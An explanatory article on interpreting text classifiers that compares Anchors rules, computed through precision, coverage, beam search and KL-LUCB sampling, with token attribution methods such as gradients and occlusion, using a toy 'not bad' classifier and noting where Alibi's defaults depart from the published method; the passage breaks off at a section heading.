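# Anchor rules and token attribution as explanations of text classifiers

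## What do anchor rules and token scores say about a prediction?

A text classifier is a program that assigns a text a label from a fixed list, such as spam or not spam, or positive or negative review. The program reads the text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It typically computes a number from them and compares it with a threshold to choose the label. Developers build most classifiers by training them on labelled examples, and the result is often a neural network with millions of numerical weights. A reader can learn almost nothing from those weights about what in the text led to the label.

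Two families of methods try to explain a trained classifier's predictions without altering the classifier. Anchors, published in 2018, produces a short rule built from words of the text, such as "if these words are present, the label is positive." Attribution methods give each token a numerical score that represents its part in the prediction. Both outputs are local explanations, meaning they explain one prediction and not the whole classifier. Anchors needs only black-box access, so its user can submit texts and record the labels without seeing inside the classifier. Some attribution methods also need only this access. Others also use the network's gradients, which measure how the output responds to tiny changes in the numbers that encode each token.

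### Why people want them

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it labelled 94% of held-out posts correctly. When they explained one of its predictions, the influential words included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which are unrelated to either subject. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training texts, and 99% of those texts were in the atheism class. On web pages about the same subjects, the classifier's accuracy was only 57.3%. A second version, trained on data from which people had removed many such words, reached 69.0% on the web pages, but choosing by test accuracy would have ruled it out because it scored 88.6% on the newsgroup posts.

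Researchers use the term "shortcut" for a surface pattern like this, which predicts the label in the training data but not in general. A shortcut can span several tokens. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) cites earlier findings that film-review classifiers largely ignore the rest of a review once it contains a phrase such as "3 out of 10".

Anchor rules and token scores can also help check whether a classifier is fair. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, applied their method to a model that predicts re-arrest from tabular records of released prisoners. One resulting rule was that the model predicts re-arrest if the prisoner is male, black and unmarried, has one to five priors, and committed a crime that was not against property. They concluded that it would be unfair to base bail decisions on the model. A similar problem arises in text,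 where hate speech classifiers tend to associate the mere mention of a group of people with the label "hateful". Balkır, Nejadgholi and colleagues (2022), in *Necessity and Sufficiency for Explaining Text Classifiers*, designed their token scores to expose this association.

Explanations are also used by people who must decide whether to act on a prediction. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, gives the example of fact-checking, where users want to know how a model reached its verdict so that they can decide whether, and how, to rely on it. The 2016 LIME paper reports a small experiment on this kind of decision, with photographs instead of text. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 pictures in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. Of 27 graduate students, 10 trusted the classifier after seeing ten of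 its predictions, and 3 trusted it after seeing which parts of each picture had counted towards the label. The number who mentioned snow as a possible feature rose from 12 to 25. The same students answered both times, so some of the change may come from a second look at the pictures.

### One sentence, two outputs

The methods are easiest to compare on a classifier whose rule is fully known. Take one that scores restaurant reviews by the formula

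s = 0.5 − n − 2b + 4nb,

where n is 1 if "not" is present and 0 otherwise, and b is 1 if "bad" is present and 0 otherwise. The label is positive if s is above 0 and negative if it is not. No other word has any effect. "Not" by itself lowers the score by 1 and "bad" by itself lowers it by 2, but the last term adds 4 when the two occur together, so that "not bad" counts as praise.

| Words present | s | Label |
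|---|---|---|
| "not" and "bad" | 1.5 | positive |
| neither | 0.5 | positive |
| "not" alone | −0.5 | negative |
| "bad" alone | −1.5 | negative |

The text to explain is "The food is not bad", for which s is 1.5. The natural anchor is the rule "if the text contains 'not' and 'bad', the label is positive". The simplest way to score the tokens is to delete each one in turn and record how far s falls. Deleting "not" leaves "bad" on its own, so s falls from 1.5 to −1.5 and "not" scores 3. Deleting "bad" lowers s to −0.5, so "bad" scores 2.

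| | The | food | is | not | bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the anchor? | no | no | no | yes | yes |
| Score by deletion | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 2 |

The same words stand out in both rows, but the rows mean different things. The anchor is a prediction that the label will almost always stay positive if "not" and "bad" are kept and the other words are changed at random. The rule's precision is the share of these altered texts that keep the label. Ribeiro and colleagues required at least 95% in their examples, and in the toy classifier it is 100%. "Not" would fail as an anchor by itself, because if "bad" remained in half of the altered texts, only that half would keep the positive label. An anchor applies only to texts that contain all its words, and the share of texts to which it applies is its coverage. It gives no information about other texts, such as reviews with neither word, which are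 also positive.

A score of 3 for "not" is harder to interpret. Deleting the word lowers s by 3, but if we start from "The food is" and add one word, "not" changes s by −1 and "bad" by −2. Both pairs of scores are correct for the same sentence and classifier, yet they have opposite signs. A score's meaning depends on how the method defines contribution, and real methods define it differently. Bastings and colleagues show four common methods applied to one film-review sentence and one classifier. One gives the token "eastwood" the highest score, two give it the lowest, and the other gives it a middling one. A developer who suspected that actors' names were swaying the label could take this as evidence either way.

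### From LIME to Anchors

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin developed anchors to address a weakness in LIME, their own earlier method for scoring tokens. LIME, introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?*, removes random subsets of words, collects the classifier's outputs and fits a weighted sum to them; the weights serve as token scores. A companion paper, *Model-Agnostic Interpretability of Machine Learning* (2016), states the underlying assumption that a simple model may approximate a complicated classifier near one input even where no simple model could do so everywhere. But nobody can tell how far from that input the approximation holds. Someone who sees a positive weight on "not" in a "not bad" review may expect "not" to count towards a positive prediction in a "not good" review as well. Late in 2016, *Nothing Else Matters* replaced the weights with an if-then rule, chosen so that "changes to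 the rest of the instance do not matter" with high probability. This version, called aLIME (anchor LIME), looked for the shortest rule that was precise enough. The 2018 Anchors paper kept the if-then rule, but its search, described in the next section, favours the rule with the highest coverage, meaning the one that applies to the most texts, among those that pass the precision threshold.

### Sufficient, necessary and contributing words

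Calling a word "important" can mean several things, and Balkır and colleagues separate two of them. A word is necessary to the extent that changing it changes the label, and sufficient to the extent that keeping it preserves the label however the other words change. In their example, "I hate women", the word "women" should be fairly necessary for a perfect hate speech classifier, because "I hate oranges" is not hate speech. It should also have low sufficiency, because mentioning women is not hateful. A single score for "women" cannot show both how necessary and how sufficient the word is.

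Anchors looks for conditions that are sufficient for a prediction. In the strict version, which comes from logic, *On The Reasons Behind Decisions* (2020) defines a sufficient reason as a minimal property of the input that can trigger the decision. An anchor only has to be sufficient with high probability, under a stated way of changing the rest of the input. In *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency*, Watson, Gultchin and colleagues (2021) prove that an anchor's precision is the same quantity as their probability of sufficiency. They also point out that Anchors doesn't measure necessity.

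Even in the toy classifier, whether a word is necessary depends on the definition of necessity. If a word is necessary when deleting it flips the label, then "not" and "bad" are each necessary. But deleting both leaves s at 0.5 and the label positive, so by the same test the pair is not necessary. *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) defines a set of features as necessary if removing it returns the output to its uninformative starting level. If that level is the 0.5 of a text with neither word, the pair is necessary and neither word alone is. Removing the pair brings s to exactly 0.5, while removing only "not" leaves it 2 points below 0.5 and removing only "bad" leaves it 1 point below. Watson and colleagues define necessity as the share of inputs with the given label that satisfy the rule. If the four combinations of words were equally common, half of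 the positive texts would contain both "not" and "bad", and the anchor's necessity would be 50%. None of these definitions is wrong, but a claim that a word was "necessary" is incomplete unless it specifies the definition.

A word can also contribute to a prediction without being necessary or sufficient. Mothilal and Tan (2020), in *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations*, describe a model with three yes-or-no features worth 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1, which returns "yes" when the total is at least 0.5. Suppose all three are present, for a total of 0.6. Removing one of the small features leaves 0.5, which is still enough for "yes", so that feature is not necessary. By itself it yields only 0.1, so it is not sufficient either. It still adds 0.1 to the total, which a token score could record. The large feature together with either small one is enough for "yes", so there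 are two equally good anchor rules, but Anchors returns only one. A reader who saw only that rule might wrongly conclude that the other small feature played no part.

In Mothilal and Tan's tests on three datasets about income and credit, the highest-scoring features were often neither necessary nor sufficient for a prediction. They used LIME and SHAP, another widely used attribution method, and looked for altered inputs that would receive a different label while restricting which features could change. On two of the datasets, changing features outside the top three produced more label flips than changing any one of the top three did. These datasets were tables with named columns, but there is little reason to expect the rankings to be more reliable for sentences, where a word's meaning depends on its neighbours.

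### Faithfulness and plausibility

An explanation can also be wrong without anyone noticing. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish plausibility, how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, how accurately it reflects the process behind the model's prediction. The newsgroup explanation shows that the two can differ widely. "Posting" and "Host" are absurd reasons for calling a text atheist, and the explanation was valuable because it included them. Highlights on religious vocabulary would have looked far more convincing and hidden the classifier's fault. Jacovi and Goldberg think a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst kind when a judge relies on it to interpret a prediction of reoffending.

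It follows that we can't test whether an explanation is faithful by asking people if it looks right, or even by finding that it helps them. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the classifier is correct and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the highlights on content words and would make better decisions, even though every highlight was false. Sun therefore treats usefulness to the user as a separate quality, called utility.

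Few explanations are completely faithful, because a short summary of a complicated model loses information. Jacovi and Goldberg ask for degrees of faithfulness rather than a yes-or-no judgment. One also has to specify what the explanation should be faithful about. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) defines faithfulness for a particular model, a family of interventions (allowed changes) and a tolerance. The scores must predict the measured effects of those interventions to within the tolerance. The deletion scores of 3 and 2 predict the effects exactly if the only intervention is deleting one word. If deleting both words is also allowed, adding the scores predicts a fall of 5, but the true fall is 1.

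### Behaviour and internal computation

All of this describes which inputs lead to which outputs, not how the program computes them. Suppose one program implements the toy classifier by evaluating the formula, and another by looking up the answer in a four-entry table. The two programs give the same output for every text, so any method that uses only texts and outputs must explain them identically.

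*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) requires attribution methods to satisfy implementation invariance, which means that two networks with equal outputs for all inputs should receive equal scores, however differently they are built. The paper's own method, integrated gradients, meets this requirement even though it uses the network's gradients. So even when a method uses a network's internals, its scores may not describe what happens inside the network.

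To infer a model's reasoning from its behaviour, researchers need the further premise that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. Jacovi and Goldberg found that existing tests of faithfulness rely on this premise. They list it as an assumption without defending it, and the two toy programs are a counterexample on any ordinary understanding of "process", since one multiplies and the other looks things up. Anchors and token scores can support the claim that the label depends on "not" and "bad" together, but not the claim that the program first detects a negation and then reverses the meaning of "bad". This limit matters little to someone who only wants to know whether header words sway the label, since any program with the same outputs would fail on the same web pages.

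## How does the Anchors algorithm find a rule?

Two quantities define an anchor, its precision and its coverage, and both depend on a procedure for altering the text. Let x be the text to explain, f the classifier and f(x) the label it assigns. The perturbation distribution, D, is the random procedure that generates altered versions z of x. In the text version that Ribeiro and colleagues describe, D swaps words for others of the same part of speech, and it favours replacements that people use in similar ways to the original. Every altered text therefore has the same length as x and reads more or less like a sentence. A rule A is a set of words from x, and it holds for any text that contains all of them. Writing D(z | A) for the same procedure with the words of A protected from change, the definitions are:

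prec(A) = the probability that f(z) = f(x), with z drawn from D(z | A)

cov(A) = the probability that A holds for z, with z drawn from D(z)

A rule is an anchor if its precision is at least a threshold τ, here 0.95. For a black-box classifier nobody can compute the precision exactly, because that would mean running the classifier on every possible altered text. The working definition therefore asks only for confidence, and the search becomes an optimisation problem:

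maximise cov(A) subject to P(prec(A) ≥ τ) ≥ 1 − δ

Here δ is the tolerated chance of error. A rule's precision is a fixed number and the randomness comes from sampling, so the condition limits how often the procedure may accept a rule that is not precise enough. Without the coverage term the problem would be trivial, because the rule that contains every word of x leaves nothing to change and so always has precision 1. However, that rule applies to almost no other text.

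### Precision and coverage in the toy classifier

The toy classifier from the previous section labels "The food is not bad" positive, and its label depends only on whether "not" and "bad" are present. For simplicity, D deletes each unprotected word independently with probability 1/2. We can then calculate precision and coverage by counting.

| Rule | Precision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| empty rule | 0.5 | 1 |
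| {not} | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| {bad} | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| {food} | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| {not, bad} | 1 | 0.25 |
| {food, not, bad} | 1 | 0.125 |
| all five words | 1 | 0.031 |

Under the empty rule, the four combinations of "not" and "bad" are equally likely. Two of them are positive (both words, or neither), so the precision is 0.5. Protecting only "not" or only "bad" leaves the precision at 0.5, because the other word remains in half of the altered texts. Protecting "food" makes no difference either. The precision reaches 1 only when a rule protects both "not" and "bad". Eight rules do this, since each of the other three words can be protected or not, and the rule with only "not" and "bad" has the highest coverage.

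### Building a rule one word at a time

A program could try all 32 possible rules for a five-word sentence, but a review of 50 different words has more than 10^15, so Ribeiro and colleagues build rules from the bottom up. The simplest version of their search is greedy. It starts from the empty rule, tries adding each word in turn, keeps the extension with the highest estimated precision, and repeats until the rule passes the threshold. It does not compute coverage directly, on the reasoning that short rules tend to have high coverage.

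A greedy search can't undo a bad choice, and with the toy classifier it often makes one. In the first round, all five one-word rules have a precision of exactly 0.5. If the search breaks such ties at random, it picks "not" or "bad" with probability 2/5, and the next round completes the pair. Otherwise it keeps a useless word. Overall, it returns the two-word rule 40% of the time, a three-word rule 30%, a four-word rule 20%, and the whole sentence 10%. All of these rules have perfect precision, but a user who received {The, food, not, bad} would reasonably think that "food" affected the label.

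The full algorithm therefore uses a beam search, which keeps the B best rules from each round instead of just the best one. Each round goes as follows.

1. Extend every rule in the beam by one word, in every possible way.
2. Discard any extension whose coverage is no higher than that of the best anchor found so far.
3. Estimate the precision of the remaining candidates by sampling, and keep the B most precise.
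4. Check which of these pass the threshold, sampling further where the answer is unclear. If one that passes has higher coverage than the current best anchor, it becomes the new best.

The search ends when step 2 leaves no candidates, and returns the best anchor. Discarding low-coverage candidates is safe because adding a word to a rule cannot increase its coverage.

Ribeiro and colleagues use B = 10. In the toy example all five one-word rules fit into the beam, so the ties don't affect the search. The second round produces all ten pairs, of which only {not, bad} passes, with a coverage of 0.25. Every three-word rule has a coverage of 0.125, so the third round has no candidates and the search returns the pair. A beam of four would have been enough, since only three of the words are irrelevant and any four must include "not" or "bad".

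This is not guaranteed for longer texts. Suppose the same classifier reads a review of 50 different words that include "not" and "bad". All 50 one-word rules have the same precision, and a beam of ten chosen at random includes at least one of the two important words only about 36% of the time. The search has more chances to find them in later rounds, but by then its rules contain extra words. This is close to a worst case, because neither word helps at all without the other. In most real classifiers, "not" or "bad" would change the precision at least a little by itself, and the search could use that difference to select it.

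### Choosing among candidates as a bandit problem

Step 3 takes most of the computing time because each estimate requires running the classifier on altered texts. Giving every candidate the same number of samples would be wasteful, since a few are often enough to rule out a poor candidate, while telling two good ones apart may take hundreds.

Statisticians call this a multi-armed bandit problem, after "one-armed bandit", a nickname for a slot machine. A gambler faces a row of machines, called arms, each with its own unknown average payout, and learns about an arm only by paying to pull it. In the version relevant here, the gambler wants only to identify the best arm in as few pulls as possible, regardless of winnings along the way. *A KL-LUCB Bandit Algorithm for Large-Scale Crowdsourcing* (Mankoff, Nowak and Tánczos, 2017) gives the example of The New Yorker's cartoon caption contest, which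 receives about 5,000 captions a week. Volunteers rate the captions to find the funniest one. Most are not funny, so it makes sense to stop collecting ratings for those early and collect more for the contenders.

Anchors treats each candidate rule as an arm of a multi-armed bandit. To pull an arm, the algorithm generates one altered text that satisfies the rule and runs the classifier on it. The reward is 1 if the label stays the same and 0 if it changes, so an arm's average reward is the rule's precision.

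The algorithm must decide which arm to pull next. Jamieson and Nowak, in *Best-arm Identification Algorithms for Multi-Armed Bandits in the Fixed Confidence Setting*, trace the problem back to the 1950s and sort the popular methods by how they sample. Elimination methods keep pulling every arm still in contention and drop those that are clearly not the best. Upper confidence bound (UCB) methods always pull the arm with the highest optimistic estimate of its average. LUCB, for "lower and upper confidence bounds", pulls two arms at a time: the leader, which has the highest average so far, and the challenger, which has the highest optimistic estimate among the other arms. Sampling stops when a pessimistic estimate for the leader is above the optimistic estimate for the challenger.

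Jamieson and Nowak think LUCB is better suited than UCB to finding the best arm, and they explain why with a two-arm example. It is reasonable to pull both arms equally often until one is clearly ahead. LUCB does this, whereas UCB tends to pull the better arm far more often. The procedure that Anchors uses comes from Kaufmann and Kalyanakrishnan's *Information Complexity in Bandit Subset Selection* (2013), which also compared elimination-style "racing" with this kind of "smart sampling" and found strong evidence in favor of smart sampling.

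The "KL" in the name KL-LUCB refers to how it calculates the optimistic and pessimistic estimates. Suppose a share p of n altered texts kept the label. A candidate value q for the true precision is plausible if a coin that lands heads with probability q could easily have produced that share. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures the mismatch:

KL(p, q) = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

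KL(p, q) is 0 when q equals p and grows as they move apart. The bounds are the lowest and highest values of q for which KL(p, q) is at most β/n, where β increases with the confidence required. Taking more samples shrinks β/n, which narrows the range.

KL intervals suit anchors well because good anchors have precisions near 1. A coin that nearly always lands heads gives much steadier results than a fair one, and KL intervals take this into account, while a simpler kind of interval makes the same allowance for chance whatever the average. Mankoff and colleagues found that KL intervals help most when many of the averages are close to 0 or 1. If the best arm's average is exactly 1, the number of pulls needed to rule out a rival grows roughly in proportion to 1 divided by the gap between their averages, rather than 1 divided by the square of the gap, as it does with the simpler intervals.

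Suppose a greedy search in the toy example already has "not" and must choose a second word. The candidates are {not, The}, {not, food}, {not, is} and {not, bad}. Say {not, bad} has kept the label in 100 of 100 altered texts and {not, food} in 50 of 100. Seldon's open-source explanation library, Alibi, uses a formula for β that accounts for the number of candidates and rounds of sampling. With δ at 0.05, the formula puts the precision of {not, bad} above about 0.87 and that of {not, food} below about 0.74. These ranges don't overlap, and once the ranges for the other candidates also fall below that of {not, bad}, the search can move on.

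The five one-word rules have exactly the same precision, so no amount of sampling would separate them. KL-LUCB therefore has a tolerance, ε, and stops once the challenger's upper bound exceeds the leader's lower bound by no more than ε. With ε at 0.1 and Seldon's formula, a greedy search would still sample on the order of 3,000 altered texts for each of the five rules before picking one more or less at random. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that separating two close candidates can take a very large number of samples, and suggest raising ε or δ, or capping the number of samples. In the toy example, a beam of ten avoids this sampling in the first round too, because it can keep all five candidates without choosing between them.

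The guarantee that comes with the procedure is that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the chosen rule's precision is within ε of the best candidate's:

P(prec(A) ≥ prec(A*) − ε) ≥ 1 − δ

where A* is the most precise candidate in that round. For a beam the same statement applies to the least precise member of the chosen set, compared with the least precise member of the ideal set. Ribeiro and colleagues use ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05. The guarantee concerns the choice made within one round. It does not mean that the final rule has the highest coverage of all possible anchors, because the beam may have dropped the beginnings of a better one several rounds earlier.

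### How many samples does it take to certify a rule?

A rule qualifies as an anchor only if the lower bound on its precision is above τ, because even the best candidate may be imprecise.

Suppose a rule's true precision were 0.95. The chance that n altered texts would all keep the label is then 0.95 to the power n, which first drops below 5% at n = 59. So if 59 out of 59 samples agree, we can be 95% confident that the precision is above 0.95. The KL bound gives the same number. The simpler interval requires 600 agreeing samples because it ignores the fact that results vary less when precision is near 1.

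The figure of 59 agreeing samples applies to one rule tested once. A beam search tests many rules, and the more it tests, the more likely a bad one is to pass by luck. Seldon's code allows for this by dividing δ by 1 + (B − 1) × d, where B is the beam width and d is the number of words in the text. For the five-word sentence and a beam width of ten, the divisor is 46, and the number of agreeing samples needed rises from 59 to 134. For a 50-word text, 178 are needed. The requirement grows slowly because it depends on the logarithm of the number of tests.

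Rules whose precision is only slightly above the threshold need far more samples. If 96% of the samples keep the label, the lower bound passes 0.95 only after about 2,660 samples. Seldon's code needs only about 120 in this case, because it accepts a rule when the observed share is at least 0.95 and the lower bound is above 0.90. This guarantee is weaker, since a rule that passes may have a true precision of 0.91.

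The stated confidence is also somewhat too high. The code draws samples in batches and checks the bounds after each batch, but it doesn't tighten the requirement to account for the repeated checks, each of which gives a rule another chance to pass by luck. And with a beam of one, the divisor is 1, so the search makes no correction for the number of rules it tests.

Even a perfectly certified precision applies only to texts drawn from D. Ribeiro and colleagues also measured precision on real held-out data, for three kinds of classifier on each of three tables of personal and loan records, and the averages ranged from 93.4% to 99.7%. These results are encouraging but are little evidence about text, because for tables their procedure fills in the unprotected columns from real rows, so the altered records resemble the held-out ones. Sentences with words swapped or deleted at random are much less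 like the sentences a classifier will be used on.

### What the standard software does differently

Anyone who runs Anchors on text today is probably not running the method as published. In *A Sea of Words*, Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2023) examined the official code as it stood in February 2023 and found that its default settings differed from the published method in two ways.

The default code looks for the shortest rule that passes the precision threshold instead of the one with the highest coverage. Lopardo and colleagues explain that computing coverage can take a lot of time and that a collection of texts to compute it on is often unavailable. How much this matters depends on the definition of coverage. One definition is the probability that a sample from D contains the rule's words. If D keeps each word with probability 1/2, a rule of k different words has a coverage of 1/2 to the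 power k, provided none of them is repeated in the text. All rules of the same length then have the same coverage, and the shortest rule has the highest. Lopardo and colleagues instead define coverage as the share of documents in a real collection that contain the anchor's words, which is much closer to what a user wants to know. By this definition, a shorter rule can have lower coverage, because a single unusual word can occur in far fewer texts than a common phrase. Their example is a positive restaurant review with the anchor {great, not, bad, fine}, which has a precision of 0.97 and a coverage of 0.12. By the first definition, its coverage would be 1/16, or about 0.06, as would that of any other four words that each occur once in the review, however rare they are in other reviews.

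The other departure is that the code, by default, replaces words with the token "UNK", for "unknown", instead of with similar words. It makes n copies of the text. For each unprotected word, it draws the number of copies in which to replace the word, then chooses those copies at random. Lopardo and colleagues prove that this is equivalent to flipping a fair coin for every unprotected word in every copy. For a classifier that ignores words it has never seen, replacing a word with "UNK" is the same as deleting it, so the toy calculations above also describe the default code. For other classifiers, the output on a sentence full of "UNK" may have little to do with the sentence's meaning, and the choice of replacement can change which rule the algorithm finds.

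Alibi goes further. The documentation page Seldon's *alibi.explainers.anchors.anchor_text* lists defaults that differ from the paper's on almost every point.

| | Ribeiro and colleagues | Alibi's text defaults |
|---|---|---|
| Precision threshold τ | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Error chance δ | 0.05 | 0.1 |
| Tolerance ε between candidates | 0.1 | 0.15 |
| Beam width B | 10 | 1 |
| Rule returned | highest coverage found | first that passes |
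| Replacement for a removed word | a similar word | "UNK", with probability 0.5 |

A beam of one is the greedy search, so a user who keeps these defaults loses the protection against ties that the beam was meant to provide. The defaults also make the guarantee much weaker. The paper requires 95% confidence that a rule's precision is at least 0.95, while Alibi's defaults, combined with the 0.05 margin in its search code, give a nominal 90% confidence that the precision is above 0.90. These settings make the program faster, and users can change them, but a reader who assumes that an "anchor" in Alibi's output meets the paper's definition will trust the rule too much.

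Alibi also tests the empty rule, which contains no words, before any other. If the label stays the same under nearly every random change to the text, the program returns the empty rule as the anchor. According to Alibi's guide, this can be typical of very imbalanced datasets, where a classifier gives almost everything the same label. An empty anchor means that no particular word was needed to keep the label under the changes tried, though it can look like a malfunction.

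Results can also vary between runs. When a classifier is very confident about a text, many short rules may pass the threshold. Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2023), in *Understanding Post-hoc Explainers*, point out that the official code then returns one of them at random. A word's absence from the anchor is therefore weak evidence that the word didn't matter. Running the search several times can reduce the risk of wrongly dismissing a word, and it takes little time, since Ribeiro and colleagues report that each of their explanations took between a few seconds and a few minutes.

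### Limits that the method's developers name

Some predictions have no short anchor. If the classifier is close to undecided about a text, almost any change flips the label, and a rule has to hold nearly all of the text fixed to be precise. Ribeiro and colleagues show this with a classifier that predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. It gave one man a 0.57 probability of earning more, and the anchor had nine conditions, including his age, race, education and occupation, though the record contained only 12 features. A reader learns almost nothing from such a rule except that the case is close. Ribeiro and colleagues concede that LIME's token scores may be more useful here, even though it is unclear which other inputs they apply to.

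They expect the same difficulty with very rare classes. If a classifier assigns a label to few texts, random changes will usually push a text out of that class, and only a long and specific rule can keep it in. This is awkward when detecting threats or fraud, where the rare label is often the one that most needs explaining.

Anchors can also contradict each other. Two rules taken from different texts may both apply to a third text and predict different labels for it. High precision does little to prevent this, as the toy classifier shows. It labels "The food is bad" negative, and deleting words at random never adds a "not", so the rule "if the text contains 'bad', the label is negative" has a precision of 1. The rule {not, bad}, which predicts positive, also has a precision of 1. Both rules apply to "The food is not bad". They conflict because the alterations used to test the first rule never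 included "not". Ribeiro and colleagues consider such conflicts unlikely, partly because every anchor has high precision by construction. If one occurred, they would alert the user, recommend further investigation and perhaps raise the precision threshold. A higher threshold would not help in this case, since both rules already have a precision of 1.

"Anchors: High-Precision Model-Agnostic Explanations" describes choosing a perturbation distribution as an open problem for every method that works by altering inputs. The alterations must be varied enough to reveal the classifier's behaviour and must act on parts of the input that people can understand. For some kinds of data, there is no known good way to produce such alterations. The paper also leaves untested how sensitive the results are to B, ε and δ.

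### Choosing anchors to describe the whole classifier

A developer who wants to know how the classifier behaves in general has to look at several anchors, and a random selection may be narrow or repetitive. Ribeiro and colleagues choose the anchors with submodular pick, a procedure they first developed for LIME. It selects K anchors from a collection so that together they apply to as many validation examples as possible.

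It starts with the anchor that applies to the most examples, then repeatedly adds the one that applies to the most examples not yet covered, until it has K. "Submodular" means that returns diminish. An anchor adds at most as much to a large selection as it would to a smaller one within it, because the larger selection may already cover some of the same examples. For problems of this kind, the step-by-step method provably reaches at least 63% of the coverage of the best possible set of K anchors.

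For a classifier made of 400 decision trees, tested on the records of released prisoners, a randomly chosen anchor applied to 4.8% of cases on average. Ten anchors chosen by submodular pick covered about 50%. Ten average anchors could have covered at most 48%, even with no overlap, so submodular pick must have chosen some that were broader than average. Each further anchor would have covered fewer new cases than the one before.

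Ribeiro and colleagues suggest that submodular pick also makes conflicts rarer, because it favours anchors that overlap little. But it selects for coverage without checking whether an anchor's prediction is correct for the examples it covers. Suppose the toy classifier's validation set contains equal numbers of reviews with "not" alone, "bad" alone, both words and neither. Under random deletion, a review with neither word stays positive whichever words are removed, so its anchor is the empty rule, "the label is always positive". Submodular pick would choose this rule first because it applies to every review, although it is wrong for half of them. If we exclude empty rules, the procedure picks {not} and {bad}, each of which predicts negative and applies to half of the reviews. Adding {not, bad} would then gain no coverage, because the other two already cover every review that contains both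 words. The selection would omit the only anchor that describes how the classifier treats "not bad", and both anchors it included would give the wrong label for that phrase. A developer can catch this by running the classifier on the validation examples that each chosen anchor covers and counting how often its label matches the anchor's prediction.

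## How do attribution methods score each token?

An attribution method gives every token a number, whereas an anchor can leave words out. Scoring would be easy if the toy classifier's formula were just s = 0.5 − n − 2b. "Not" would always contribute −1 and "bad" −2, and most methods would return those numbers. But the real formula also includes the term 4nb, which adds 4 points only when both words are present, so every method needs some way to credit those points to individual tokens.

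| Credit for the 4 joint points | "not" | "bad" | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| none to either word | −1 | −2 | −3 |
| half to each word | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| all 4 to each word | 3 | 2 | 5 |

For "The food is not bad", s is 1.5, and for a text with neither "not" nor "bad" it is 0.5, so the two words together raise the score by 1. Only the values in the middle row add up to 1. The bottom row counts the joint points twice, but it correctly shows how much the score changes if one word is deleted. When attribution methods disagree on this sentence, it is mostly because some give the values in the middle row and others give those in the bottom row.

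### Gradients

A neural network first converts each token into an embedding, a list of often several hundred numbers. The gradient of the output f with respect to token i's embedding, written ∇ᵢf(x), is a list of the same length that gives the output's rate of change with respect to each number. Gradient methods therefore show which tokens the output is most sensitive to at this exact input.

In the toy classifier, each word has one number, n for "not" and b for "bad". If we let these numbers vary smoothly between 0 and 1, each word's gradient score is the slope of s with respect to its number. The score for "not" is −1 + 4b, which is 3 when "bad" is present, and the score for "bad" is −2 + 4n, which is 2 when "not" is present.

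A common variant, gradient times input, multiplies each number in the gradient by the matching number in the embedding and adds up the results:

score of token i = ∇ᵢf(x) · xᵢ

Both inputs are 1 in the toy example, so the scores are again 3 and 2. For a linear classifier, the product is weight times value, which is what the token contributes. For any other classifier, treating the product as the token's contribution assumes that the slope stays the same between the input's value and zero.

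Both methods need little computation, just one forward pass through the network to get the output and one backward pass to get the gradients. They also need access to the network's weights. Their main weakness is that a gradient describes the function only very near the input. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. This function rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and is flat after that. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so x gets a score of zero, even though x is the only reason the output is 1. A text classifier's output can flatten in the same way when it already assigns its label a probability near 1.

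### From a vector to a single number

A gradient with several hundred entries per token has to become one number before anyone can highlight the text. The L1 norm adds up the sizes of the entries, ignoring their signs. The L2 norm squares them, adds them and takes the square root. Some researchers take the plain average, and gradient times input uses the embedding as well. Here are three invented tokens with two-number embeddings:

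| Token | Gradient | Embedding | L1 norm | L2 norm | Mean | Gradient × input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (3, −4) | (2, 1) | 7 | 5 | −0.5 | 2 |
| B | (2, 2) | (−1, 3) | 4 | 2.8 | 2 | 4 |
| C | (6, 0) | (0, 1) | 6 | 6 | 3 | 0 |

The L1 norm ranks token A first, the L2 norm and the mean both rank C first, and gradient times input ranks B first and C last. The norms are never negative, so they cannot show whether a word supports the label or counts against it.

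The mean is the hardest of these to defend. Suppose a developer flipped the sign of the first number in every embedding and of every weight that multiplies it. The network's outputs, both norms, and gradient times input would stay the same, but A's mean would change from −0.5 to −3.5. A score that depends on such an arbitrary choice can't be very informative about the word. Bastings and colleagues planted words as shortcuts for BERT, a widely used language model, and found that the L2 norm was very good at identifying them and the mean was bad at it.

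### Deleting one word at a time

Occlusion, also known as leave-one-out, is the method that the first section used to score the toy sentence:

score of token i = f(x) − f(x without token i)

Leave-one-out scores each token by how far the classifier's output falls when that token is removed, which anyone can understand and check. It needs only black-box access, provided the classifier returns a score, not just a label. It takes one run per token, plus one for the original text. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) calls this computationally prohibitive for modern deep models. A single restaurant review takes a few dozen runs, which is manageable, but the number grows quickly with long documents or large collections.

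Its scores for the toy sentence, 3 and 2, match the gradient's because s is linear in each word when the other word stays fixed, so the slope equals the full drop. In a real network, the two methods' scores usually differ.

Occlusion can also undercount, the opposite of double counting. Suppose another classifier lowers a review's score by 2 if the review contains "awful", "terrible" or both. In a review with both words, deleting either one leaves the classifier's score unchanged, so occlusion gives each word a score of 0. A reader would conclude that neither word mattered, although together they lowered the review's score by 2.

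### Making the scores add up

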